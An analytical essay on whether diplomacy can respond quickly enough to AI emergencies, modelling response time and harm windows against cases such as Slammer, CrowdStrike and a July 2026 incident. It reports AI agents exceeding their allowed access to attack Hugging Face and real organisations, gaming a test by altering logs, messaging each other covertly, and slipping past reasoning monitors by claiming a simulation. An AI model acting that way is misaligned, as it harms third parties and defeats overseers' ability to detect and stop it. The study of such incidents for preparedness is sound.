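# Can diplomacy keep up with fast AI emergencies?

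## The argument that diplomacy is too slow

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm and somebody has to act at once. The companies, networks and data centres involved are spread across many countries, so an emergency in one can quickly concern others, and governments have begun to plan ways of warning and consulting each other. The United States and China, for instance, were planning a channel for rapid warnings in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The main doubt about such plans is that diplomacy tends to take days, while software can do a great deal of damage in minutes.

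AI emergencies can arise from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm. In December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok discovered that they could upload photographs of real people and tell it to undress them. Grok then produced thousands of such images an hour, some of them of minors, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. In a malfunction, a system fails to do what its operator intends. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an autonomous American military system that loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. Milder malfunctions have already happened, such as coding assistants deleting databases that nobody had told them to touch. In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control, with no easy way to regain it.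 Observers use that term for a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

When an emergency starts, one government can notify another that an event has happened or is under way. Elmgren and Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, propose that notifications between Washington and Beijing contain only technical facts and not assign blame. In one version of their plan, the State Department would handle the American side with expertise from the government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry would work with the country's internet regulator. Governments can also consult, which means exchanging views before they decide what to do. A notification can be a single message, but a consultation needs a reply, which each side usually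 has to agree on internally first. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, distinguish the two and place consultation after the incident.

### The premises and the people who hold them

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Serious AI emergencies do their harm in minutes or hours.
2. Notification and consultation between governments take days.
3. A response slower than the event cannot change its outcome.

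Therefore diplomacy cannot matter in such emergencies.

This argument is a reconstruction. Writers on AI crises tend to accept one or two of its premises and then propose a remedy, and it is hard to find one who accepts its conclusion.

Gruetzemacher (2026) supports Premise 1 in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warning that some kinds of loss of control "could occur faster than human decision cycles". Ruhl describes a scenario in which China learns that an advanced system from a laboratory in a third country is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington "may have only minutes" to work together. Both are conjectures about future systems. An emergency can also be urgent without being over in minutes. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, define their subject as readiness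 for "time-sensitive" threats, and Elmgren and Koh exclude slow-onset problems from their definition of an incident, but an event that gave governments a week to act would fit both definitions.

There is evidence for premise 2. Elmgren and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the American and Chinese militaries, requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks. Slow formal reporting rules are weaker evidence than they seem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity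 breach. These deadlines are outer limits, and they govern reporting, which a briefing on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, separates from response. A company reports after the event so that an authority can keep oversight, but it responds in real time to contain the damage.

The British think tank Chatham House (2026) comes closest to making the full argument. It expects long-running multilateral dialogue to be too slow for an AI emergency, and it thinks pure improvisation would also take too long. It proposes preparing beforehand by drafting agreements, setting up back-channels between decision-makers, and creating emergency powers that take effect under pre-defined conditions.

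Ruhl proposes an AI hotline, citing the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after a missile crisis in which the Soviet embassy had relied on a runner to take its messages to Western Union. Tang (2026), Taiwan's former digital minister, proposes a regional liaison network for AI crises that would build on the existing contacts between cybersecurity response teams. A Just Security article proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever a harm crosses a border. That would have been fast enough to help in the Grok affair, when major jurisdictions reacted within days and the images were still appearing, but it would be too slow to help in Ruhl's stock-market scenario.

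Most of these replies dispute premise 2. They propose speeding up consultation or holding it before the crisis, but they leave open whether faster consultation would be fast enough. Answering that requires comparing how long consultation takes with how much time an emergency allows.

### Response time and the harm window

The harm window, $H$, is the time from the start of an event to the point after which nobody can prevent its main harm. The response time, $R$, is the sum of four delays:

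$$R = d + a + c + x$$

Here $d$ is the time until someone able to respond detects the event, and $a$ is the time it takes to assess what is happening and how bad it is. The decision time, $c$, counts only any consultation with other governments, assuming the rest of the decision is quick. The action time, $x$, is how long it takes to carry out the decision. A response comes in time if $R < H$.

Consultation is to blame for a failure only when

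$$d + a + x < H \le d + a + c + x$$

The argument that diplomacy is too slow applies to a middle range of cases, in which a response would arrive in time without consultation but too late with it. Suppose the harm window is ten hours, detection, assessment and action together take five, and consultation takes six. The response arrives an hour late, whereas without consultation it would have arrived with five hours to spare. But if nobody notices the event for three days, the response fails whatever the diplomats do, and if the harm window is a month, the six hours hardly matter. The width of the middle range depends heavily on delays unrelated to diplomacy.

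There are reasons to expect those other delays to be long. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which leaves officials to argue about the threshold during the incident. It adds that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report only after harm is confirmed. It proposes earlier escalation, which would shorten $a$, for incidents where severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

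The sum also assumes that each step waits for the one before it, but action often won't have to wait for consultation. A company can disconnect its own servers while two foreign ministries are still arranging to talk. In that case, $c$ doesn't add to the time it takes to stop the event. It adds time only where the action needs another government's consent, information or practical help, for example because the machines are on its territory.

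### What a delay costs

How much harm a late response lets through depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose it doubles every $\tau$, as it may when malicious software copies itself from machine to machine. Harm that starts at $D_0$ has grown to $D_0 \cdot 2^{t/\tau}$ after a time $t$. A response that takes effect at time $R$ halts it at $D_0 \cdot 2^{R/\tau}$; the same response without consultation would have halted it at $D_0 \cdot 2^{(R-c)/\tau}$. Dividing the one by the other gives the multiplier for the delay:

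$$\frac{D_0 \cdot 2^{R/\tau}}{D_0 \cdot 2^{(R-c)/\tau}} = 2^{c/\tau}$$

The starting level and the other three delays cancel out of the multiplier. But harm stops growing when nothing is left to damage, so if $K$ is the most harm the event can do, the multiplier cannot exceed $K$ divided by the harm that would have occurred with the quicker response.

For a consultation of six hours, the result looks like this.

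| Doubling time | Doublings in six hours | Multiplier, ignoring the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,160 | about $10^{650}$ |
| 1 hour | 6 | 64 |
| 1 week | 0.036 | 1.025 |

The figure for a ten-second doubling time has no physical meaning, because the harm reaches its ceiling almost at once. A program spreads from one machine to a billion in thirty doublings, which take five minutes at that rate. If a response without consultation was possible within those five minutes, consulting loses everything that response would have saved. Otherwise consulting adds no harm, because the harm has already reached its ceiling. At a doubling time of one week, six hours of talks add about 2.5 per cent to the harm, which most governments would presumably accept to avoid acting on a misunderstanding.

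If harm doubles every hour, the speed of diplomacy matters a great deal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes CRITIC, the American system for rushing critical intelligence to the White House, which in its first year cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. A delay of nine and a half hours would multiply the harm about 724 times, while a delay of one hour would only double it. CRITIC moves messages inside one government, so it does not show that two rivals could agree that quickly, but it does suggest that states may be able to shorten delays of hours.

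By the same formula, a consultation can last at most about 14 per cent of the doubling time if the extra harm is to stay under ten per cent. That allows 23 hours if harm doubles every week, eight minutes if it doubles every hour, and a little over one second if it doubles every ten seconds.

Some harm grows at a steady rate instead of doubling. Gomez and colleagues put Grok's peak output at about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. If that rate held, a six-hour delay would add about 40,000 images. That is dreadful for the people in them, but the harm grows only in proportion to the delay. Other events may do all their damage at once. No response can undo that damage, so a response can affect only what happens afterwards.

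### Three things a response can aim at

So far, a response has meant stopping the event, but governments may also want to limit the spread of the harm and prevent a conflict over the event. The time available differs for each goal.

The window for stopping an event closes when its main harm is done. The company that runs the system and the state that hosts it are usually best placed to act in that window, and premises 1 and 2 are strongest there.

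Limiting the spread of harm means protecting those it has not yet reached, and the time left to act differs for each of them. One of the emergencies that Wasil and colleagues work through is the theft of a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The copying may be over before anyone notices, but the thieves may then pass the weights on and use them for months, so a warning can still help a government that has not yet felt any effect. A notification is enough for that purpose and requires no consultation.

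The window for preventing a conflict may open only after the event has ended. It opens when another government notices the harm and starts to ask who caused it, and it closes when that government strikes back or commits itself to doing so. In Ruhl's case of the stray military system, a call to the Chinese military would let them know that nobody intended whatever the machine is doing, even though it would not bring the machine back. This window can be short too. In a scenario study by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president, and proof of the fake might come too late to hold back public demands for a tougher American response. But the length of this window depends on how quickly legislators and voters react, and has little to do with the doubling time of a piece of software.

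Premise 3 is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that a response slower than the event cannot stop the event, which is close to true by definition but does not bear on the other two aims. It could also mean that a slower response cannot change anything that follows from the event, including who else suffers and whether two states fight. The sceptic's conclusion that diplomacy cannot matter requires this wider reading, which the speed of software alone cannot establish.

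The narrow reading has some evidence behind it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated the capabilities governments would need across a set of imagined AI crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other states ranked near the top under nearly every rule for setting priorities. When the researchers counted only measures that break the chain of harm, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed system, the highest scorer. They also judged that governments could rarely use any of these capabilities within a scenario's timescale without preparing beforehand. The study is a small pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team supplied the ratings itself and treats the ranking as tentative. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if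 coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends one.

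## How fast AI emergencies unfold

Premise 1, that serious AI emergencies do their harm in minutes or hours, is true of only some emergencies. The harm can take anywhere from minutes to months, depending on the slowest step it requires. A computer worm only has to copy itself across a network, whereas an intruder has to find a way through unfamiliar systems, and somebody making a biological weapon has to wait for organisms to grow.

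### Minutes

The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, spread faster than any worm before it. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. At the initial rate, going from one infected machine to 75,000 would take about 16 doublings, or two minutes and twenty seconds. The actual spread took longer because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks.

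By the delay formula, waiting 1.2 seconds longer during the early spread would have allowed ten per cent more infections. No engineer could have read an alert in that time, and even with $c = 0$ people could not have responded within the harm window. The ten-minute window applied only to stopping infections, however. Slammer had no instructions to destroy anything and did its damage through a flood of traffic, which knocked out cash machines and delayed flights. Network operators could still reduce that damage hours later by filtering out the traffic. Much less can be recovered after a worm wipes disks, as NotPetya did in 2017.

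Slammer could spread so fast because the program fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. A large AI model is far bigger. If its weights fill one terabyte, sending one copy over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours, and the receiving machine needs suitable chips to run it. An AI system could therefore write and release a worm that spreads as fast as Slammer, but it could not copy itself nearly that fast. It might get round this by putting a small program on each machine that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. But then whoever controls the servers that run the model can disable all the copies at once.

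Accidents can cause harm nearly as quickly as attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Microsoft estimated that the update had by then disabled about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike was unusually well placed to respond because it had caused the problem and needed nobody's permission to undo it. Withdrawing the update spared the machines that had not yet received it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand. Six days later, the company's chief executive reported that 97 per cent were back online. A government that heard about the outage a day late could still have helped with the recovery.

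Neither case involved AI. The nearest AI equivalent may be automated systems that react to each other, as trading programs did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Gruetzemacher imagines AI agents competing for a shared resource, such as energy or money, and exhausting it before people can intervene. Premise 1 is right about such events, but consultation matters least to their outcome, because any response that waits for a human comes too late.

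### Days

In October 2026, software maintainers raced to patch two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by nearly 70 per cent of websites, before attackers could exploit them. The flaws let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Both sides had help from AI. OpenAI took part in the research that uncovered the flaws (Krebs, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, 2026), and a security firm saw attackers testing tools they had written with AI (Greig, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

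Word of the flaws leaked on 20 October. That day PHP's maintainers announced that they would release fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, or earlier if the details became public or attacks began, as Redmond reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026). Overnight, dozens of government agencies issued warnings. At 03:02 the network company Cloudflare put up filters against the attacks. The fixes came out at 13:40, a little over ten and a half hours later, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), which cites the EU's cybersecurity agency.

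Some attackers had a head start. Amazon dated one attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October, in a statement that Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*. The attempt did not necessarily succeed. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) reports that a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that held 2,000 dollars in Bitcoin as bait. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

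It is hard to give this event a single harm window, because each website had its own. A site's window closed when an attacker got in, and its owner could remove the danger by installing the fix or taking the site offline, as hundreds did. Website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 19 November the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete repair in October, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

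The people fixing PHP didn't have to wait for governments to agree, and the official warnings went out before the fixes did. When harm unfolds over days, agencies have time to send warnings, at least if they already know whom to warn and what to tell them.

### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also took days. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and agents (copies of a model that act on their own) attacked Hugging Face's servers, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

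The times below are in UTC. They come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the technical report published with it, and Hugging Face's forensic summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The last column shows the time elapsed since the first action that Hugging Face could reconstruct.

| Date and time | Event | Distance from first reconstructed action |
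|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 57 days before |
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents gain internet access that OpenAI had not intended; around this time an OpenAI team notices such access | 43 days before |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, and they let it continue | about 12 days before |
| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 3 days before |
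| 9 July, 02:28 | First reconstructed action | 0 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server | 2 days after |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last reconstructed action | 4½ days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | 7 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert | 10 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 10½ days after |
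| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations | 11 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose the link | 12 days after |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents over those four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents were busiest on 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds on average, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

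The decisive part of the incident took much less time than the whole. At 16:07 on Saturday 11 July, agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. They went from a foothold on one machine to control of several server clusters in under 13 hours, as Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). A security team that worked only office hours could have missed all of it. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

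Accounts differ slightly on when Hugging Face detected the attack. In its disclosure on Thursday 16 July, the company said it had done so "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended with the last reconstructed action, Hugging Face would have detected it on the previous Saturday. Either way, Hugging Face detected the attack and responded within days, while OpenAI alerted it almost six days after the last reconstructed action there.

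OpenAI began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. A few hours mattered here because by then agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems. By OpenAI's account, they were reading 956 stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Full containment took longer. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

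The attack had been public for four days before the two companies identified the culprit, which they did within a day by talking to each other. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. If the companies had been in rival countries, somebody would have needed a way to start that conversation. Schneier, a security expert, argues that the attack would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The window for preventing such a crisis would have opened by 16 July, three days after the attack ended.

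### Months

An emergency unfolds more slowly when it requires physical work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons in 1990 and sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, as Danzig, Sageman and colleagues recount in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Nobody died, because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. An AI system might have told its members about the mistake and saved them a lot of reading. It could not have made cultures grow much faster or equipment arrive sooner, so even a group with good advice would probably need months.

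Governments would have a long time to prevent such an attack but much less time to respond once the pathogen was released. If an epidemic doubles every three days, cases grow by about 6 per cent during a six-hour consultation and by 59 per cent during two days of talks.

Gradual loss of oversight may be slower still. Gruetzemacher counts it as a form of loss of control when people depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them, or can no longer agree to switch them off. Such a decline may never raise an alarm, and it would not count as an AI emergency until late in the process, because no particular day before then requires immediate action. There is still a harm window, which closes when switching the systems off stops being a real option. The process is slow enough that six hours of consultation would make no difference, although six years of inconclusive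 talks might.

### What loss-of-control scenarios assume

Published scenarios give very different speeds for a loss of control, largely because their writers choose the speed to suit the problem they want to study. In Ruhl's stock-market scenario, governments have minutes to respond. Gruetzemacher describes both agents that act too fast for human oversight and a slow slide into dependence. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a time-sensitive loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). This is evidence of how people cope with a fast scenario, not of how fast a real loss of control would be. Exercise designers also have a reason to favour fast scenarios, since the players have to finish.

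In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, catastrophe comes more than two years after the first clear warning. An AI company's staff find evidence in 2027 that their most advanced system is working against them, but the company keeps using it. In mid-2030, that system's successors kill most of humanity within hours.

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how quickly an AI system becomes more capable with the harm window, which is how quickly an event does damage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a take-off fast if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. This refers only to growth in capability. A system developed over years could still cause a disaster in ten minutes, and one that improved overnight might need months to build anything in the physical world. A fast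 take-off would still make planning harder, because the system responders face might be far more capable than the one they prepared for days earlier.

### Whether events will get faster

Some parts of real incidents now take only about an hour. In May 2026 an AI agent took data from a database less than an hour after an attacker got into the first machine, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, which cites the security firm Sysdig. IST describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 put a software package on the public internet. In the roughly one hour it was available, the package ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

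Better models should waste less time on dead ends, and many copies can search at once. In July, agents also shared what they learned. After one found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours, according to METR, an independent research group quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Human attackers would have trouble recruiting that quickly. OpenAI concludes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

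There is a limit to what extra copies can do, because some steps have to wait for others. A rule from computing known as Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share $s$ of the time goes on steps that must happen one after another, then multiplying the number of agents by $n$ speeds up the whole by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $s$ was one fifth in the July attack. Ten times as many agents would then have shortened the attack from four and a half days to about 30 hours, and no number of agents could have shortened it to less than about 22 hours. To finish in minutes, the agents would also have had to speed up the sequential steps, for example by finding the right flaw at the first attempt. More capable models may manage that. But agents also get in each other's way. In July, one told the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, and another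 complained that its peers were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

Defenders can speed up too. Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse the attack in hours instead of the usual days. That shortened its assessment, $a$, but only helped after the company had noticed the intrusion. The July figures may also be a poor guide to how fast agents would attack under pressure. IST points out that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, so they had little reason to hurry. Agents that expected someone to shut them down might finish the attack in a day, or they might rush and make mistakes.

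The trend therefore supports premise 1 for purely digital events, where harm windows could plausibly shrink from days to hours. The support is much weaker for emergencies that need laboratories or factories, at least until machines do most of the work there too.

### Weeks of preparation and an hour of harm

Suppose an AI system spends six weeks collecting passwords without anyone noticing, then uses them all in one hour to shut down a country's hospitals. A sceptic would say that the emergency lasted an hour, which gave diplomacy no chance. Someone else could say that it lasted six weeks and that people failed to detect it until the last hour.

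The answer depends on when the event started, but the test for a timely response does not. Moving the start back by six weeks adds six weeks to the harm window $H$ and the same six weeks to the detection time $d$. The difference between them stays the same, and that difference is the time left once somebody has noticed:

$$L = H - d$$

A response comes in time if $a + c + x < L$. $L$ measures how fast the event is for the people who have to respond. If they discover after two weeks that passwords are being collected, $L$ is four weeks and an hour. If they notice nothing until a hospital goes dark, $L$ is less than an hour.

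The July incident shows how much $L$ can vary within one event. If the deadline is 04:38 on 11 July, when secrets first left a Hugging Face server, the OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised internet access around 26 May had about 45 days. The staff who investigated the alert of 27 June had about two weeks, and those who opened a security incident on 5 July had five days and nine hours. The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the deadline, and OpenAI stopped the runs less than six hours later. At that speed, a response on 5 July could have come in time even with two days of consultation added.

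These weeks look more useful in hindsight than they did at the time. In June, the responders knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but still advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but a harmless test could have produced the same signals. A company that stopped all work at every odd message would soon struggle to do research. So preparation lengthens $L$ only if it leaves traces that somebody can recognise as dangerous.

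The PHP flaws had a similar history. The public race lasted less than a day, but consensus decisions and a shortage of specialists had already slowed work on one of the flaws for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Those months before the leak were the best time for slow, careful coordination.

Premise 1 is strongest if a system can hide its preparations. The agents in July put considerable effort into altering the logs of their actions, though according to METR, this was to fool the program that scored their test. A system that did the same to mislead a security team could cut $L$ from weeks to an hour without acting any faster.

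## The delay before anyone notices

If an AI emergency stays hidden for ten days, a day of consultation at the end is a small part of the delay. This suggests that slow detection, rather than diplomacy, is the main bottleneck in such cases. The same reasoning doesn't apply to emergencies that everyone notices at once.

Four delays are easy to confuse. Detection latency, the $d$ in the formula for response time, ends when someone able to respond discovers the event. Dwell time, a cybersecurity term, is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before being discovered, so it excludes anything the intruder did before getting in. Responders may then need more time to recognise that AI is involved, and still more for attribution, which means establishing which system, and which company or state, is behind the event.

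In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face had recognised by 16 July that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but attribution took until 20 July. The delay in detection also depended on who was responding. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI noticed days later.

Hugging Face could cut off the agents' access without knowing whose they were, but nobody could ask OpenAI to stop them before learning that they were OpenAI's. Recognition and attribution therefore add to the assessment time, $a$, only when the response depends on them.

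A quicker way to talk would not have helped the two companies much. By OpenAI's account, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, to ask whether its own data was affected. On that account, the companies were in contact three days before either knew that the attack had come from OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) puts the first contact at around 20 July.

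Responders also had trouble assessing the attack. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on it, wrote for the training institute SANS that responders could not tell stray test code from real hacking tools, so they rebuilt about a third of Hugging Face's infrastructure from clean copies. They also tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models' safety guardrails blocked much of this work, and the team switched to a Chinese model that it could run itself.

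### Dwell time in ordinary intrusions

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Intruders stayed hidden for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14 per cent.

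Attacks seemed to be speeding up at the same time. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and hand their access to other groups, which may lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

These findings are compatible because hand-off time and dwell time measure different things. The hand-off has become shorter because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, instead of selling the access later. The second group can then use those tools whenever it likes. The 22 seconds therefore measure how soon a more dangerous group can get in, not how soon it does harm or anyone notices. With the shorter hand-off, defenders no longer have a working day to look into a minor alert.

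The median dwell time also depends on the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Mandiant attributes the longer median largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the spies favour devices such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring software.

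A change in the mix of cases can raise the median dwell time even when victims detect similar intrusions sooner. Suppose that investigators handle five intrusions in one year, with dwell times of 4, 8, 11, 20 and 120 days, the longest being an espionage case. The median is 11. The next year, a second espionage case replaces the four-day one, and victims discover the other four intruders sooner. The dwell times are now 7, 10, 14, 110 and 110 days, and the median has risen to 14.

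Mandiant can count only the intrusions it investigates. Its data leave out intruders nobody has found yet, which makes the median too low. The median may also be too high, because companies that catch an intruder within minutes may never need Mandiant's help. It's hard to say which error is larger. A rise in the median can be good news, because finding a spy who has been hiding for a year pushes it up.

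The figures are also only a rough guide to AI emergencies. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so the figures mostly describe human intruders. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, victims learned of the breach from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. An AI agent that breaks into a network to finish a task has no such reason to announce itself.

Late detection can also slow attribution. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, an espionage tool, lasted 393 days on average before discovery. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder, they have deleted the record of how it got in.

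### What AI companies found when they looked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to check its own tests for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In three incidents, involving six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It was supposed to attack practice targets, but a configuration mistake had left it with internet access.

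The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so at least twelve weeks passed before Anthropic noticed. It began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and told the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. The incident had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity. The four incidents took far longer to discover than they lasted. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

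In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour. Removing it did not require knowing that an AI system had written it, which Anthropic itself did not realise until 24 July. But within that hour the package ran on a security company's computer and sent back passwords, which Claude used to get further into the company's systems. The quick removal stopped the package from spreading but did not stop the intrusion it had already started.

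OpenAI uses AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they were not running on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later tested whether its current monitors would have caught the incident, and concluded that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is roughly nine days earlier than the alert of 19 July, and a response as quick as the one that day would have prevented the breach.

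The result is encouraging, but it somewhat overstates how good the monitors are. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors in its reviews better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a new incident might look different. An alert also does nothing unless somebody acts on it, as OpenAI found with its alert in June. The company has since changed its rule for the most serious alerts, and responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

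In a similar check, Anthropic found that its monitors for blocking dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a set of monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that as true. Such monitors can fail when the model's own account of what it is doing is wrong.

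### Halving detection and halving consultation

Suppose that AI agents break into a hospital network from servers in another country. The hospital takes ten days to notice ($d$), twelve hours to work out what is happening and where it comes from ($a$), a day to get the other government's agreement to shut the servers down ($c$), and twelve hours to have this done ($x$). The response time is

$$R = 10 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 12 \text{ days}$$

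Suppose instead that an AI system on foreign servers causes a blackout. People notice within a minute. Tracing the cause takes two hours, consultation takes 24 hours and shutting down the system takes four.

| Event | Response time | With detection halved | With consultation halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intrusion | 12 days | 7 days | 11½ days |
| Blackout | 30 hours 1 minute | 30 hours 30 seconds | 18 hours 1 minute |

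In the first case, halving the detection time saves ten times as much time as halving the consultation time. If the harm window is nine days, halving the detection time makes the response early enough, whereas eliminating consultation would still leave it two days late. Consultation causes the failure only if the window is longer than 11 days and no longer than 12.

In the blackout, halving the detection time would save 30 seconds, while halving the consultation time would save half a day. Halving consultation saves more whenever consultation time ($c$) is longer than detection time ($d$). If detection took 14 days, the median Mandiant reports, halving it would save more time than halving even a week of talks.

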